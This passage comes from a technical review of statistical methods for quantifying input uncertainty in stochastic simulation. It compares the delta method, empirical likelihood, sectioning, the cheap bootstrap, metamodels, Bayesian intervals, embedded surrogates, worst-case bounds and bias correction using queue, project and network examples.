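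He, Feng and Song (2024), in *Efficient input uncertainty quantification for ratio estimator*, show that the usual nested design needs R to grow faster than √n and B faster than n, so the total number of runs has to grow faster than n^(3/2). They reduce the number of runs by sharing them between resamples. Their method assumes that the analyst knows the family of each input distribution, so a resample is a new set of parameter values. The analyst runs the model at a separate collection of parameter values. For each resample, she pools the outputs from the k parameter values nearest to it in this collection, averages Y and A separately, and takes the ratio of the two averages.

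Pooling reduces the noise but adds bias, because the pooled runs use neighbouring parameter values instead of the exact ones. This bias grows with the number of parameters. He et al. remove it from the two averages by weighting each run by a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability density of the run's inputs under the resample's parameters, divided by their density under the parameters that generated them. With this weighting, the number of runs only has to grow faster than n, regardless of the number of parameters.

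They tested this on two problems. The first was to estimate the average completion time of a 13-task project, given that an early stage finished quickly. The second was to estimate the average number of customers in a small queue. All methods had the same number of runs. The table gives coverage at a nominal 95%, with average interval widths in parentheses.

| Output | n | Usual ratio | Nearest neighbours | Neighbours with likelihood ratios |
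|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 50 | 100% (2.48) | 86% (0.91) | 97% (1.08) |
| Project | 1,000 | 100% (0.88) | 86% (0.18) | 96% (0.21) |
| Queue | 50 | 99% (1.18) | 78% (0.66) | 94% (0.82) |
| Queue | 1,000 | 100% (0.32) | 84% (0.11) | 95% (0.14) |

The usual ratio overcovers even with more than 600 runs per resample, as it did for the project with n = 1,000. Nearest neighbours alone undercover in the table because few simulated parameter values are close to the most extreme resamples, which determine the interval's limits. Spreading the simulated values evenly over the region that contains the resamples raised the coverage of the nearest-neighbour intervals to between 93% and 96%.

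Likelihood ratios were less successful for a portfolio of stock options, where the target was the portfolio's average value when the stocks had done badly. Coverage was 82% with 50 observations and 91% with 1,000. Spreading the simulated values evenly raised coverage to 88% and 93%. The method improves greatly on the usual ratio's very wide intervals, but it doesn't guarantee correct coverage in small samples.

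### A band for the whole output distribution

An average waiting time does not show how often customers wait more than half an hour, which may be what a manager most needs to know. Chen, Liu and Lam (2022), in *Distributional Input Uncertainty*, construct a band meant to contain the output's distribution function, P(Y ≤ t), at every t simultaneously. The analyst can read limits for any quantile or tail probability from this one band.

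If the input distributions were known, she could use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band. For 95% coverage, the band extends 1.36/√R above and below the share of R runs with outputs up to t, or about 0.043 with 1,000 runs. When the runs use F̂, this band narrows around the wrong distribution function as R grows, just as the conventional interval narrows around θ(F̂).

The inflated band adds the input error. At each t, the total error is approximately the sum of two independent random curves, one for the finite input data and one for the finite number of runs. The analyst finds the necessary width as follows:

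1. She chooses a grid of values of t and uses subsampling to estimate the variances and covariances of the input error at these points.
2. She draws a random input-error curve with these covariances and a random noise curve like the one behind the classical band, and adds them.
3. She records the largest absolute value of the sum on the grid.
4. She repeats the two previous steps many times and uses the 95% quantile of the recorded values as the distance from the estimated distribution function to each edge of the band.

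Only the subsampling and the estimate of the distribution function require model runs. *Quantifying Distributional Input Uncertainty via Inflated Kolmogorov-Smirnov Confidence Band* (Chen, Lam and Liu, 2024) proves that the band has asymptotically exact coverage when R grows in proportion to n, each run uses a fixed number of draws, and the output distribution is continuous.

Subtracting the noise can make a variance negative, and subtracting it from every variance and covariance can similarly produce an invalid covariance matrix, from which the analyst cannot sample curves. The 2022 version makes this subtraction, but the 2024 version leaves it out and accepts some upward bias in the variances so that the matrix is always valid.

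The 2022 experiments concerned the average wait of the first ten customers in a queue, with traffic intensities of 0.5 and 0.9 and between 300 and 2,000 observations for the input that had less data. With subsamples of about 30 observations and as many runs per subsample, coverage was close to 95% in almost all cases. Each coverage figure comes from 200 repetitions, so its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. When the number of runs per subsample was less than about two-thirds of the subsample size, the bands were usually very wide and had 100% coverage. When it was much larger than the subsample size, coverage was too low, probably because a budget of 1,000 runs then allowed as few as ten subsamples. Chen and colleagues recommend spending 20% to 30% of all runs on the covariances and the rest on the distribution function itself.

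## Intervals that need fewer model runs or no nested resampling

The nested bootstrap and its refinements run the model on dozens or thousands of resampled data sets. Other methods get an interval from a few data sets, or from runs on the original data alone. They need less computing but rely more heavily on assumptions, usually that the output is nearly linear in the input distribution or that its error is nearly normally distributed.

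### The delta method

The delta method calculates the input variance V² from the influence function instead of from the variation in outputs between resamples. In the busy queue example, multiplying the error in each estimated rate by a derivative gave V² without any resampling. When θ has no formula, the analyst has to estimate the derivatives by simulation. With parametric inputs, she can change one parameter slightly, rerun the model and measure the change in output, which takes at least one extra set of runs per parameter. With empirical distributions, she would have to put a little extra weight on each observation in turn, which takes a set of runs per observation. The results would also be very noisy, because she would divide the difference between two noisy averages by a tiny change in weight.

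Lam and Qian (2017), in *Optimization-based Quantification of Simulation Input Uncertainty via Empirical Likelihood*, get all the influence values from a single set of runs under F̂. Each run draws T values from the n recorded ones and, by chance, draws some more often than others. If the runs that drew a four-minute service time unusually often also had long waits, that observation has a positive influence. Let Nᵣⱼ be the number of times run r drew observation j. The estimated influence is the average over the R runs of

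(Yᵣ − Ȳ)(nNᵣⱼ − T),

which is n times the covariance between the output and the count. The 95% interval is then Ȳ ± 1.96√(V̂² + σ²/R), with

V̂² = [ĝ(X₁)² + … + ĝ(Xₙ)²]/n² − Tσ²/R.

With several inputs, the analyst adds up the corresponding terms for each.

The subtraction is necessary because each estimated influence has a high variance, approximately nTσ²/R. A run draws any given observation only T/n times on average, so when n is large, most runs contain little information about it. Squaring the estimates turns this noise into an upward bias. In the simple model whose runs add up T service times, the noise variance is n/R times the variance of the true influences. An analyst with 500 service times and 500 runs who skipped the subtraction would therefore get twice the correct input variance. Even with the subtraction, she needs many more runs than observations to estimate each influence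 reliably, and V̂² can be negative, as in the nested bootstrap.

Even with exact influence values, the interval would be approximate, because it relies on a straight-line approximation. In the busy queue, the mean time in the system is 1/(μ − λ), or 5 minutes. With 500 observations of each input, the estimated gap between the two rates has a standard deviation of about 0.057 around its true value of 0.2. When the gap is overestimated, the estimated time is too low and the estimated slope is too shallow, which makes the interval too narrow. The interval misses the true mean whenever the gap is overestimated by more than about 1.4 standard deviations, and almost never when it is underestimated, so its coverage is about 92%.

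The shortfall is larger in small samples. Lam and Qian simulated a queue that starts empty, with an arrival rate of 0.95 and a service rate of 1, to estimate the tenth customer's expected wait. They had 30 observations of one input and 25 of the other. With 2,000 runs, 95% delta-method intervals had 85% coverage. Using 50,000 runs raised coverage only to 87%, so run-to-run noise was not the main cause. More than half of the intervals extended below zero. Truncating them at zero would not raise coverage, because the true expected wait cannot be negative.

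With 120 and 100 observations, coverage rose to 92%. The delta method also did well on two projects whose duration is the longest of several sums of task times. Coverage was 95% for a project with five tasks, three of which had only 30 observations, and 94% for one with 14 tasks and 25 to 30 observations per task. Lam and Qian suggest that the method worked for the five-task project because the duration is close to a linear function of the task times.

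### Empirical likelihood

Art Owen introduced empirical likelihood in 1988 as a way to build intervals without assuming a family of distributions. The analyst gives observation j a weight wⱼ instead of 1/n and looks for the smallest and largest outputs that she can get from plausible weights. The likelihood of a set of weights is their product, which is largest when they are all equal. For a 95% interval, she considers all weights that add up to 1 and satisfy

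−2[log(nw₁) + … + log(nwₙ)] ≤ 3.84.

These are the weights whose likelihood is at least 15% of the maximum. The limit of 3.84 is 1.96², the 95% quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. With several inputs, the analyst sums the logarithms across all inputs. Lam and Qian prove that the limit stays at 3.84 because there is still only one target.

For the service times of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 minutes, the resulting interval for the mean is 2.1 to 7.2 minutes. The weights put 62% of the probability on the ten-minute time at the upper limit and 54% on the one-minute time at the lower limit. The interval extends 3.2 minutes above the estimate of 4 but only 1.9 below it, which suits skewed data. A symmetric interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate would run from 1.2 to 6.8. Reweighting, like nonparametric resampling, never produces a service time outside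 the recorded range.

In a simulation, searching over all the weights directly is impractical because each new set of weights requires new runs. Lam and Qian use the influence values to find the weights and then return to the model:

1. Make R₁ runs under F̂ and estimate every observation's influence, as in the delta method.
2. Find the allowed weights that make the weighted sum of influences smallest and those that make it largest. This takes no model runs.
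3. Run the model R₂ times under each of the two reweighted distributions. The two average outputs are the limits of the interval.

The linear approximation only selects the weights. The limits themselves come from the model, so a waiting time cannot have a negative lower limit.

The averages in the last step contain run-to-run noise. If the analyst ignores it, the intervals undercover unless R₂ is large. If she moves each limit outwards by 1.96σ/√R₂, they overcover, because input error and noise partly cancel and she should not add their margins in full. Lam and Qian's preferred version moves each limit outwards by

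1.96[√(V̂² + σ²/R₂) − V̂],

which raises the total margin to approximately 1.96√(V² + σ²/R₂). In the queue with 120 and 100 observations and only 50 runs per limit, coverage was 90% without a correction, 99% with the full margin and 94% with the preferred version.

With 30 and 25 observations, the delta method had 85% coverage and the empirical likelihood intervals had between 89% and 96%, depending on the version and how Lam and Qian divided the 2,000 runs. The 96% came from the version that overcovers. The comparison is fairer when the intervals have negligible run-to-run noise. In that case, empirical likelihood had 92% coverage, the percentile bootstrap 91% and the delta method 87%. Empirical likelihood is therefore about as accurate as the bootstrap, and its main advantage is that the analyst does not have to divide her runs carefully. With the same 2,000 runs, the percentile bootstrap's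 coverage ranged from 91% with 50 resamples to 99% with 1,000, while the preferred version of empirical likelihood stayed between 90% and 92%.

The choice between the delta method and the preferred version makes less difference when the target is a small probability. Lam and Qian estimated the probability, about 7.5%, that the 14-task project takes longer than 1.5 time units, with 100 to 120 observations per task. Both methods had about 93% coverage. With only 50 runs per limit, coverage fell to 91% for the preferred version and 58% for the uncorrected version. Lam and Qian recommend a few hundred runs per limit for such targets.

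Their proofs require R₁ to grow faster than n, each run to use a fixed number of draws, and at least one input to have a first-order effect on the output. They knew of no simulation in the literature without such an effect, but it can disappear in a system tuned to its best possible performance, like the one discussed earlier.

### Sectioning

The analyst can avoid estimating influences or separating the two kinds of error by dividing her data into parts. Glynn and Lam (2018), in *Constructing Simulation Output Intervals Under Input Uncertainty via Data Sectioning*, split each input's data into k equal sections. They build an estimated input distribution from each section, run the model r times on it, and average the outputs to get Y₁, …, Yₖ. If Ȳ is the mean of these averages and S their standard deviation, the 95% interval is

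Ȳ ± tₖ₋₁S/√k,

where tₖ₋₁ is the 97.5% quantile of the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Each section has its own input error and its own run-to-run noise, so S already reflects both.

The method works with fitted families or empirical distributions. It also suits dependent data recorded over time, such as service times that are long on busy days. If the dependence fades quickly enough, long blocks of consecutive observations are almost independent. An ordinary bootstrap would lose the dependence between observations by scrambling their order.

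The main assumption is that each section has enough data for its average output to be approximately normal and centred near the true value. If the bias of an output based on n observations is c/n, outputs based on n/k observations have a bias of kc/n, and averaging k of them does not reduce it. In the busy queue, splitting 500 observations of each input into ten sections leaves 50 per section. About 13% of these sections have a higher estimated arrival rate than service rate, so about three-quarters of the time at least one of the ten simulated queues would grow without limit. Using fewer sections makes this less likely but gives a wider interval, since tₖ₋₁ is 4.3 with three sections and 12.7 with two.

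*Cheap Bootstrap for Input Uncertainty Quantification* (Lam, 2022) tested sectioning on two models with 50 runs per section. For the average wait of a queue's first ten customers, with 100 observations of each input, coverage stayed between 93% and 95% with two to 20 sections. For a computer network with 13 inputs and 30 to 60 observations of each, coverage was 94% to 96% with up to ten sections but fell to 88% with 12 and 38% with 20, when each section contained no more than three observations per input. The average width rose from 3.3 with seven sections to 8.5 with 20, so most of the intervals must have been centred in the wrong place rather than too narrow, as one would expect from bias.

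### The cheap bootstrap

Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, avoids small sections by drawing full-size resamples, but only a few of them. Suppose for now that the analyst can compute θ(F) without noise. She draws B resamples and calculates

S² = [(θ(F*₁) − θ̂)² + … + (θ(F*_B) − θ̂)²]/B.

The 95% interval is θ̂ ± t_B S, where t_B is the 97.5% quantile of the t distribution with B degrees of freedom. With one resample, the interval is θ̂ ± 12.7|θ(F*) − θ̂|.

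The interval is valid even with a single resample, which gives a very poor estimate of the standard error, because the t distribution accounts for that imprecision. In large samples, the real error θ̂ − θ(F₀) and each resampled error θ(F*) − θ̂ have approximately the same normal distribution. They are also approximately independent, since the resampled error has that distribution whatever the observed data are. Dividing the real error by S therefore cancels the unknown standard deviation and leaves a ratio with a t distribution. When B is 1, this is a ratio of two independent normal variables with the same standard deviation, which is beyond ±12.7 only 5% of the time.

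The five service times show how unstable the interval is when B is 1. Their mean is 4 minutes, and the three bootstrap samples from the beginning had means of 3.8, 5.6 and 2.4. The interval would be 4 ± 2.5 minutes using only the first sample and 4 ± 20.3 using only the second. With all three, S is 1.31, t₃ is 3.18 and the interval is 4 ± 4.2. Five observations are too few for the normal approximation, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

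Intervals from few resamples are wider, but the extra width shrinks quickly as the number of resamples grows. The table compares their average width with that of an interval from unlimited resamples, assuming normal errors.

| Resamples | Multiplier t_B | Average relative width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.71 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 4.30 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.57 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.05 |

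Five or ten resamples are therefore a sensible choice, and Lam does not recommend using only one or two in practice. An earlier result by Peter Hall suggested that 19 resamples were enough for a 95% interval.

To test the method, Lam estimated the 60% quantile of an exponential distribution from 100 observations. Coverage was 92% with one resample and 93% with two. The method requires the same normal limit as the ordinary bootstrap, and it does not correct for bias or skewness. Lam acknowledges that the method's intervals are less accurate than refined bootstrap intervals that use unlimited resamples.

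In a simulation, the analyst has to estimate θ̂ and every θ(F*) from runs. If she makes R runs on the original data and R on each resample, all the resampled errors share the noise in the original estimate, so they are no longer independent of its error. Lam gives two solutions:

- Keep the original estimate as the centre in the formula for S, but use a multiplier large enough for any ratio of input uncertainty to noise. The analyst can calculate it by drawing normal random numbers, without running the model. Coverage in large samples is at least 95%.
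- Replace S with the ordinary standard deviation of the resampled averages around their own mean, and use t with B − 1 degrees of freedom. This requires at least two resamples, and coverage approaches exactly 95%.

The second solution works because the original estimate uses the same number of runs as each resampled estimate. Both have variance V² + σ²/R, so there is no extra noise to subtract. The nested bootstrap had to subtract noise because its point estimate used many more runs than each resampled estimate.

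Lam tested both versions on the queue and the network from the sectioning experiment, with 50 runs per data set. The table shows coverage for the queue at a nominal level of 95%, with average interval widths in parentheses.

| Resamples | Centred on original estimate | Centred on resample mean | Basic bootstrap | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% (2.77) | 94% (6.46) | 31% (0.34) | 27% (0.34) |
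| 5 | 96% (1.78) | 94% (1.71) | 68% (0.71) | 53% (0.71) |
| 10 | 95% (1.61) | 93% (1.47) | 82% (0.94) | 67% (0.94) |
| 20 | 95% (1.52) | 94% (1.37) | 90% (1.09) | 74% (1.09) |

For the network, both versions had coverage between 95% and 97%, even with 20 resamples, where sectioning had 38%. The basic and percentile intervals do badly because a few resamples are not enough to estimate the extreme quantiles. An analyst who can run 1,000 resamples would not have this problem.

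With ten resamples of 50 runs each, plus 50 runs on the original data, the cheap bootstrap uses 550 runs. The subsampling method in the previous section used 1,500 and also required choosing a subsample size. However, the cheap bootstrap's point estimate still has all the noise of a 50-run average. The theory for both versions also assumes that R grows in proportion to n, so large data sets still need more runs.

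### Replacing the model with a fitted surface

If one run takes hours, even ten resamples may be too many. A metamodel is a formula that predicts the expected output from the input parameters. Barton, Nelson and Xie proposed in 2014 that analysts fit one to a limited number of runs and then use it in place of the model for thousands of bootstrap resamples, which takes almost no time. Xie and colleagues extended the method to account for errors in the fitted surface. The analyst

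1. describes each input distribution by a few numbers, such as its mean and standard deviation;
2. resamples the data to find the region in which these numbers are likely to lie;
3. spreads a set of design points over that region and runs the model several times at each;
4. fits a surface to the average outputs;
5. draws new resamples, predicts the output for each from the surface, and takes the quantiles of the predictions.

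Stochastic kriging fits the surface by treating the unknown function as one draw from a family of smooth random functions. Its prediction at a new point depends most on the simulated outputs nearby. Each prediction has a standard error, which is larger far from the design points and where the runs are noisy. To include this error in the interval, the analyst replaces each prediction with a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean is the prediction and whose standard deviation is the standard error.

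Xie and colleagues tested both versions on their four-station network, which has 13 input parameters and an average of 12.67 customers. With 5,000 observations of each input, 20 design points and ten runs at each point, nominal 95% intervals had 71% coverage if they ignored the error in the surface and 91% if they included it. With 130 design points and 100 runs at each, coverage was 95% and 96%, respectively.

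Ignoring the surface error does more harm when there are more data. With the same 200 runs but only 50 observations of each input, intervals that ignored the surface error had 92% coverage. More data make the resamples more alike, so the interval narrows around the surface's prediction while much of the error in that prediction remains. But the intervals with 50 observations were of little practical use, because so many of the resampled networks were unstable that the average width was more than 300 customers.

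The method becomes impractical with many input parameters because the design points have to fill a region with one dimension per parameter. Trying two values of each parameter would take 8,192 combinations for a network with 13 parameters and more than 10³³ for the 112-parameter network in the previous section. Analysts use far fewer points and assume the surface is smooth between them. A common rule is ten design points per parameter, which is 130 for the smaller network and 1,120 for the larger one. Fitting the surface also becomes slow because it involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each design point.

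For the same reason, the method needs parametric input distributions. An empirical distribution has a separate weight for every observation, so it cannot be reduced to a few numbers without losing information. Xie and colleagues also assume that the inputs are independent, that the analyst knows their distribution families, and that the first few moments identify each distribution. The last assumption excludes some heavy-tailed distributions.

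### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over the input parameters, which represents her beliefs before seeing the data, and uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior distribution. She then draws parameter values from the posterior, runs the model for each draw, and takes the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the average outputs. Like the nested bootstrap, this method requires enough runs per draw to average out the noise. Xie and colleagues point out that it also requires many draws, and that the posterior can be complicated to derive.

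The result is a 95% credible interval, which contains the target with 95% probability given the data, the prior and the assumed family. Its coverage is the proportion of repeated samples for which the interval contains a fixed target. This coverage averages 95% over true parameter values drawn from the prior, but can be much higher or lower for a particular value.

Suppose service times are exponential and the analyst has the usual five observations, which add up to 20 minutes. If her prior density for the service rate μ is proportional to 1/μ, the 95% credible interval for the mean service time is 2.0 to 12.3 minutes, and intervals with this prior have exactly 95% coverage. Now suppose her experience with other servers suggests a mean of about 2 minutes, and she gives this belief the weight of 20 observations. Her credible interval is then 1.7 to 3.7 minutes. If the true mean is 4 minutes,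 intervals with this prior contain it in only about 26% of samples. The narrower interval correctly summarizes her beliefs and the data, but someone who does not share those beliefs has no reason to trust it.

The two kinds of interval are usually almost the same when there is plenty of data, the family is correct and the prior does not exclude the true value. An analyst who is unsure of the family can use Bayesian model averaging, which gives each candidate family a probability and updates it with the data. This helps if one of the candidates is close to the truth, but it does not show when all of them are wrong.

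### Learned decision rules inside a simulation

Some simulated systems contain decision-making software, such as a program that assigns callers to agents. The real program may be too slow or too confidential to include in the simulation, so modellers substitute a machine-learning model trained on its past decisions. Unlike a metamodel, this surrogate replaces only one part of the simulation.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty from Machine Learning Surrogate Models Embedded in Simulation Models*, Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2025) call the resulting error surrogate uncertainty. If D₀ is the real decision rule and D̂ its surrogate, the analyst wants θ(F₀, D₀) but simulates θ(F̂, D̂). Knowing F₀ exactly would not remove the error from D̂. More training data may not remove it either, because a surrogate too simple to represent the real rule will keep making systematic mistakes. The bias may therefore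 not shrink faster than the standard error, whereas bias from estimated inputs usually does.

To estimate the combined uncertainty, they resample the training data, refit the surrogate each time, and pair the refitted surrogates with resampled input parameters. Their example is a contact centre with two groups of callers, three groups of experts and two routing rules, one for new callers and one for experts who become free. They made five versions of each rule and each of the four input parameters. This gives 15,625 combinations, so they chose 125 in which each version appeared equally often and ran the simulation ten times for each.

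Simulation with the real rules and distributions gave an expected average wait of about 1.07 minutes for the first group. The table shows 90% intervals from one data set.

| Surrogate | Share of decisions it predicts correctly | Run noise only | Inputs added | Inputs and surrogates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 97–98% | 1.10–1.12 | 1.01–1.18 | 0.94–1.13 |
| Bayesian neural networks | 92–93% | 3.67–4.36 | 1.04–7.87 | 0.72–8.23 |

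The neural networks predicted more than 90% of the decisions correctly, but the simulation that used them gave an average wait almost four times too long. So a surrogate's accuracy on individual decisions is a poor guide to the error it causes in the output. For both types of surrogate, the rule for experts who become free contributed the most uncertainty.

The experiment does not measure coverage, because it has only one data set per method. The decision-tree comparison is inconclusive because the reference value's margin of error, 0.03 minutes, is large enough to reach the narrow interval. The wide intervals for the neural networks contain the true value but are too wide to be of much use, and a more accurate surrogate would help more than a better interval.

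### When the data may not come from F₀

The methods so far assume that the observations come from the same distribution as the inputs of the system being modeled. This assumption fails if the analyst recorded service times in a quiet season but is planning for a busy one, or if the new system will attract different customers. Collecting more of the same data then narrows the interval around the wrong value, and resampling cannot reveal the problem.

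Ghosh and Lam (2015), in *Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation*, replace the assumption with a set U of distributions that the analyst considers possible. The bounds are the smallest and largest values of θ(F) for F in U, and they contain θ(F₀) whenever U contains F₀. The set may consist of

- all distributions with a given range and mean, or with a mean between two limits;
- all joint distributions of two inputs with given quantiles and a given correlation, whatever the rest of their dependence looks like;
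- all distributions within a chosen distance of a baseline, such as a distribution fitted to old data.

In the busy queue, suppose the analyst knows that arrivals follow a Poisson process with a rate of 0.8 per minute but has no usable service data. An expert says that service takes between 0 and 4 minutes, with a mean of 1. For a mean m and an average squared service time q, the expected time in the system is

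W = m + 0.8q/[2(1 − 0.8m)].

The smallest possible q is 1, when every service takes 1 minute, and the largest is 4, when a quarter of services take 4 minutes and the rest take no time. W is therefore between 3 and 9 minutes. If the expert can only say that the mean is between 0.95 and 1.05, the bounds widen to 2.5 and 11.6 minutes. Fitting a triangular distribution to the expert's figures, a common alternative, gives a single answer, but that answer depends on an assumed shape that has not been observed.

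Most models have no such formula, so Ghosh and Lam search for the bounds by simulation. They restrict F to a finite set of randomly chosen values, estimate how the output responds to changes in the probabilities, and move step by step towards the worst case while staying within U. Each step requires new model runs. The output is generally not a convex function of the probabilities, so the search may stop before reaching the true extreme, which makes the bounds too narrow.

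The calculation resembles empirical likelihood, but the guarantee is different. Empirical likelihood puts weights only on recorded values, so the set of distributions it defines does not contain F₀ when F₀ is continuous. The analyst chooses the size of that set to give the intended coverage, which works only if the data come from F₀. Worst-case bounds instead require U to contain F₀. If the data come from F₀, the analyst can choose a set that contains it with 95% probability, such as a Kolmogorov–Smirnov band around the empirical distribution function, and the bounds then have at least 95% coverage. Otherwise, the analyst has to judge how large to make U, and the bounds have no stated coverage.

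The table summarises what each method requires. A set of runs means enough runs under one input distribution to estimate its expected output.

| Method | Model runs | Main assumptions | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta method | One set, with many more runs than observations | Output nearly linear in the input distribution | Noisy influence estimates; undercoverage in small samples |
| Empirical likelihood | One set as above, plus one for each limit | Fixed number of draws per run; a first-order input effect | Cannot go beyond the recorded values; needs an optimisation step |
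| Sectioning | One set per section | Enough data in every section | Bias with many sections, wide intervals with few |
| Cheap bootstrap | One set plus one per resample, with five to ten resamples usually enough | The usual normal limit for the bootstrap | Wide with very few resamples; no correction for bias or skewness |
| Metamodel | About ten sets per input parameter | Known families; a smooth output | Impractical with many parameters |
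| Bayesian interval | One set per posterior draw, often thousands | A prior and one or more candidate families | Coverage depends on the prior |
| Resampled surrogates | One set per combination of inputs and surrogates, plus the refitting | A surrogate flexible enough to match the real rule | Bias that more data may not remove |
| Worst-case bounds | New runs at every step of a search | The chosen set contains F₀ | Often very wide; the set may rest on judgement |

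## Correcting the bias caused by the estimated input distribution

If an output depends nonlinearly on the estimated inputs, errors in those estimates do not cancel on average, and θ(F̂) is biased. Most of the intervals described so far do not correct this bias. An analyst can estimate the bias and subtract it, but the estimate is often noisy, and subtracting it does not always improve coverage.

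### Where the bias comes from

In the busy queue with no limit on its length, the mean time in the system is W = 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the service rate and λ is the arrival rate. The true gap between the rates is 0.2 per minute, so W is 5 minutes. An analyst who underestimates the gap by 0.05 gets 6.7 minutes, and one who overestimates it by 0.05 gets 4.0. Their errors in the gap average zero, but their errors in W average +0.33 minutes.

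The influence function g describes only the straight-line part of the response. The next term in the expansion uses a second-order influence function, h(x, y), which measures how the influence of x changes when a little extra weight goes on y:

θ(F̂) ≈ θ(F₀) + (1/n) Σᵢ g(Xᵢ) + (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ h(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

Since g averages zero over F₀, the first sum causes no bias. In the double sum, h averages zero whenever Xᵢ and Xⱼ are different observations, which leaves only the n terms that pair an observation with itself. Therefore

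bias ≈ E[h(X, X)]/(2n).

With parametric inputs and independent estimates, this is half the second derivative with respect to each parameter, times the variance of its estimate, added over the parameters. In the queue, both second derivatives are 2/(μ − λ)³ = 250. With 500 observations of each input,

bias ≈ ½ × 250 × (0.64/500 + 1/500) = 0.41 minutes.

The estimated rates are also slightly too high on average, but this changes the result by only about 0.01. The input standard deviation is 1.43 minutes, so the squared bias is about 8% of the input variance. With 5,000 observations the ratio is below 1%, because the bias shrinks faster than the standard deviation.

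With 50 observations, the same formula gives a bias of 4.1 minutes and a standard deviation of 4.5, but neither figure is reliable. If the estimated gap is roughly normal, the next two terms of the expansion that contribute to the bias are 0.10 and 0.04 minutes at n = 500. At n = 50 they are 10 and 41 minutes, so each correction is larger than the one before. About 13% of the fitted queues are also unstable at n = 50. Strictly speaking, this queue has no finite bias at any sample size, because the estimated gap can come arbitrarily close to zero. Samples with a gap that small are very rare at n = 500, and the bias of 0.41 minutes describes the remaining samples. This problem does not arise for a queue with limited room, because its mean is always finite.

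### The average bias and the error in one estimate

The 0.41 minutes is the average error over repeated samples. The error in one analyst's estimate, θ(F̂) − θ(F₀), also depends on which observations she recorded. No amount of computing can give her this error, because she doesn't know θ(F₀). She can only estimate the average error, using the fitted rates instead of the true ones.

If she overestimates the gap by one standard deviation, her estimate of W is 3.9 minutes and the formula gives a bias of 0.2. The corrected estimate is 3.7, which is farther from the true 5 minutes. If she underestimates the gap by the same amount, her estimate is 7.0, the estimated bias is 1.1, and the corrected estimate is 5.9. The correction improves the high estimate much more than it worsens the low one.

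Correcting the bias can reduce coverage. The 95% delta-method interval for this queue has about 92% coverage, and nearly all of its misses come from estimates that are too low. If the analyst subtracts the estimated bias without changing the width, the intervals that already miss move farther from the true value, and coverage falls to about 90%. Because of skewness, she would need a higher upper limit as well as a better centre.

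### Estimating the bias by resampling

If A₁ is the average of θ(F*) over many resamples, the bootstrap estimate of the bias is A₁ − θ̂ and the corrected estimate is 2θ̂ − A₁.

Suppose θ is the square of the mean service time. For the five service times of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 minutes, θ̂ is 4² = 16. The squared mean averages 18 over all 3,125 bootstrap samples, so the estimated bias is 2 and the corrected estimate is 14. This simple target has an exactly unbiased estimate, which is 13.5. The bootstrap correction of 2 is smaller than the required 2.5 because the empirical distribution of a small sample has too little variance.

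The iterated bootstrap estimates this shortfall by resampling each resample. Let A₂ be the average output over these second-level resamples, here 19.6. An imaginary analyst who had only a first-level resample would estimate the bias as A₂ − A₁ = 1.6 on average, when the right answer in her case would be 2. She would be 0.4 too low, so the real analyst raises her own estimate from 2 to 2.4. The corrected estimate is now 13.6, and in general it is

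3θ̂ − 3A₁ + A₂.

A third level would give 13.52. For smooth outputs, the original bias is of order 1/n, and each level of correction typically reduces the order by another factor of n.

The iterated bootstrap needs only one second-level resample for each first-level one, because the formula uses only the overall average A₂, and averaging over the first level also averages out the randomness of the second. With 1,000 first-level resamples, the analyst needs 2,000 outputs in total. The double bootstrap for quantiles, described earlier, needs hundreds of inner resamples for each outer one because it has to estimate a separate proportion each time. Vahdat and Shashaani credit Ouysse (2013) with showing that the fast version, with one second-level resample, works for bias, and cite similar work by Chang and Hall (2015).

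Even with the fast version, a small bias is hard to measure. The resampled outputs in the queue have a standard deviation of about 1.43 minutes, so estimating a bias of 0.41 minutes with a standard error of 10% takes about 1,200 resamples, even without run-to-run noise. Most of this variation comes from the straight-line part of the response, which contributes nothing to the bias. *Orthogonal Bootstrap* (2024) handles that part with a closed formula based on the influence function and resamples only the remainder. In the queue, the remainder has a standard deviation of about 0.58 minutes, so about 200 resamples would give the same precision.

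The jackknife is an older way to estimate bias. The analyst recomputes the output leaving out each of the n observations in turn, then multiplies the average change by n − 1. In a simulation, this factor also multiplies the random noise. Morgan, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting bias due to input modelling in computer simulation*, prove that the noise variance is about n²σ²/r, where r is the number of runs per data set and σ² is the variance of a single run's output. To keep the noise variance constant as n increases, r has to grow in proportion to n², and the total number of runs in proportion to n³.

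### Bias with parametric inputs

For parametric models, Morgan and colleagues generalise the calculation for the queue. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimated parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, then

bias ≈ ½ tr(ΣH),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. To estimate H, they run the model at a set of points around the fitted parameters and fit a quadratic surface to the results. They then test whether the bias differs from zero, with enough runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a bias that would matter. In their case study, a bias matters if its square exceeds 30% of the input variance. By that standard, the bias in the busy queue is negligible with 500 observations and would start to matter at about 140.

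The method was tested on known functions of two exponential means. For a quadratic function, the average estimate matched the true bias with 100 or 1,000 observations. With ten observations, the true bias was 1.25 and the estimates averaged about 1.4, while the test detected the bias in 64% of samples instead of 80%. For a steeply curved cubic function with ten observations, the true bias was 0.48, but the estimates averaged 0.08 with 50 runs at each point and 0.90 with 500. A check on the fit of the quadratic surface gave a warning in only 62% and 36% of these cases. The method was therefore least reliable in small samples, where bias is largest.

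The case study was a call centre for NHS 111, the British health advice line. With ten days of arrival data, the average wait was 0.076 minutes and the estimated bias was between 0.0005 and 0.0019 minutes, which the test did not detect. With 26 days of data, the estimated bias was between 0.005 and 0.015 minutes, which the test did detect. In theory, the bias should shrink with more data, although the two models also differed in their arrival patterns. The quadratic surface also fitted poorly in the larger of the two 26-day experiments, which used about a million runs in its final version. The size of the bias in this system is therefore still uncertain.

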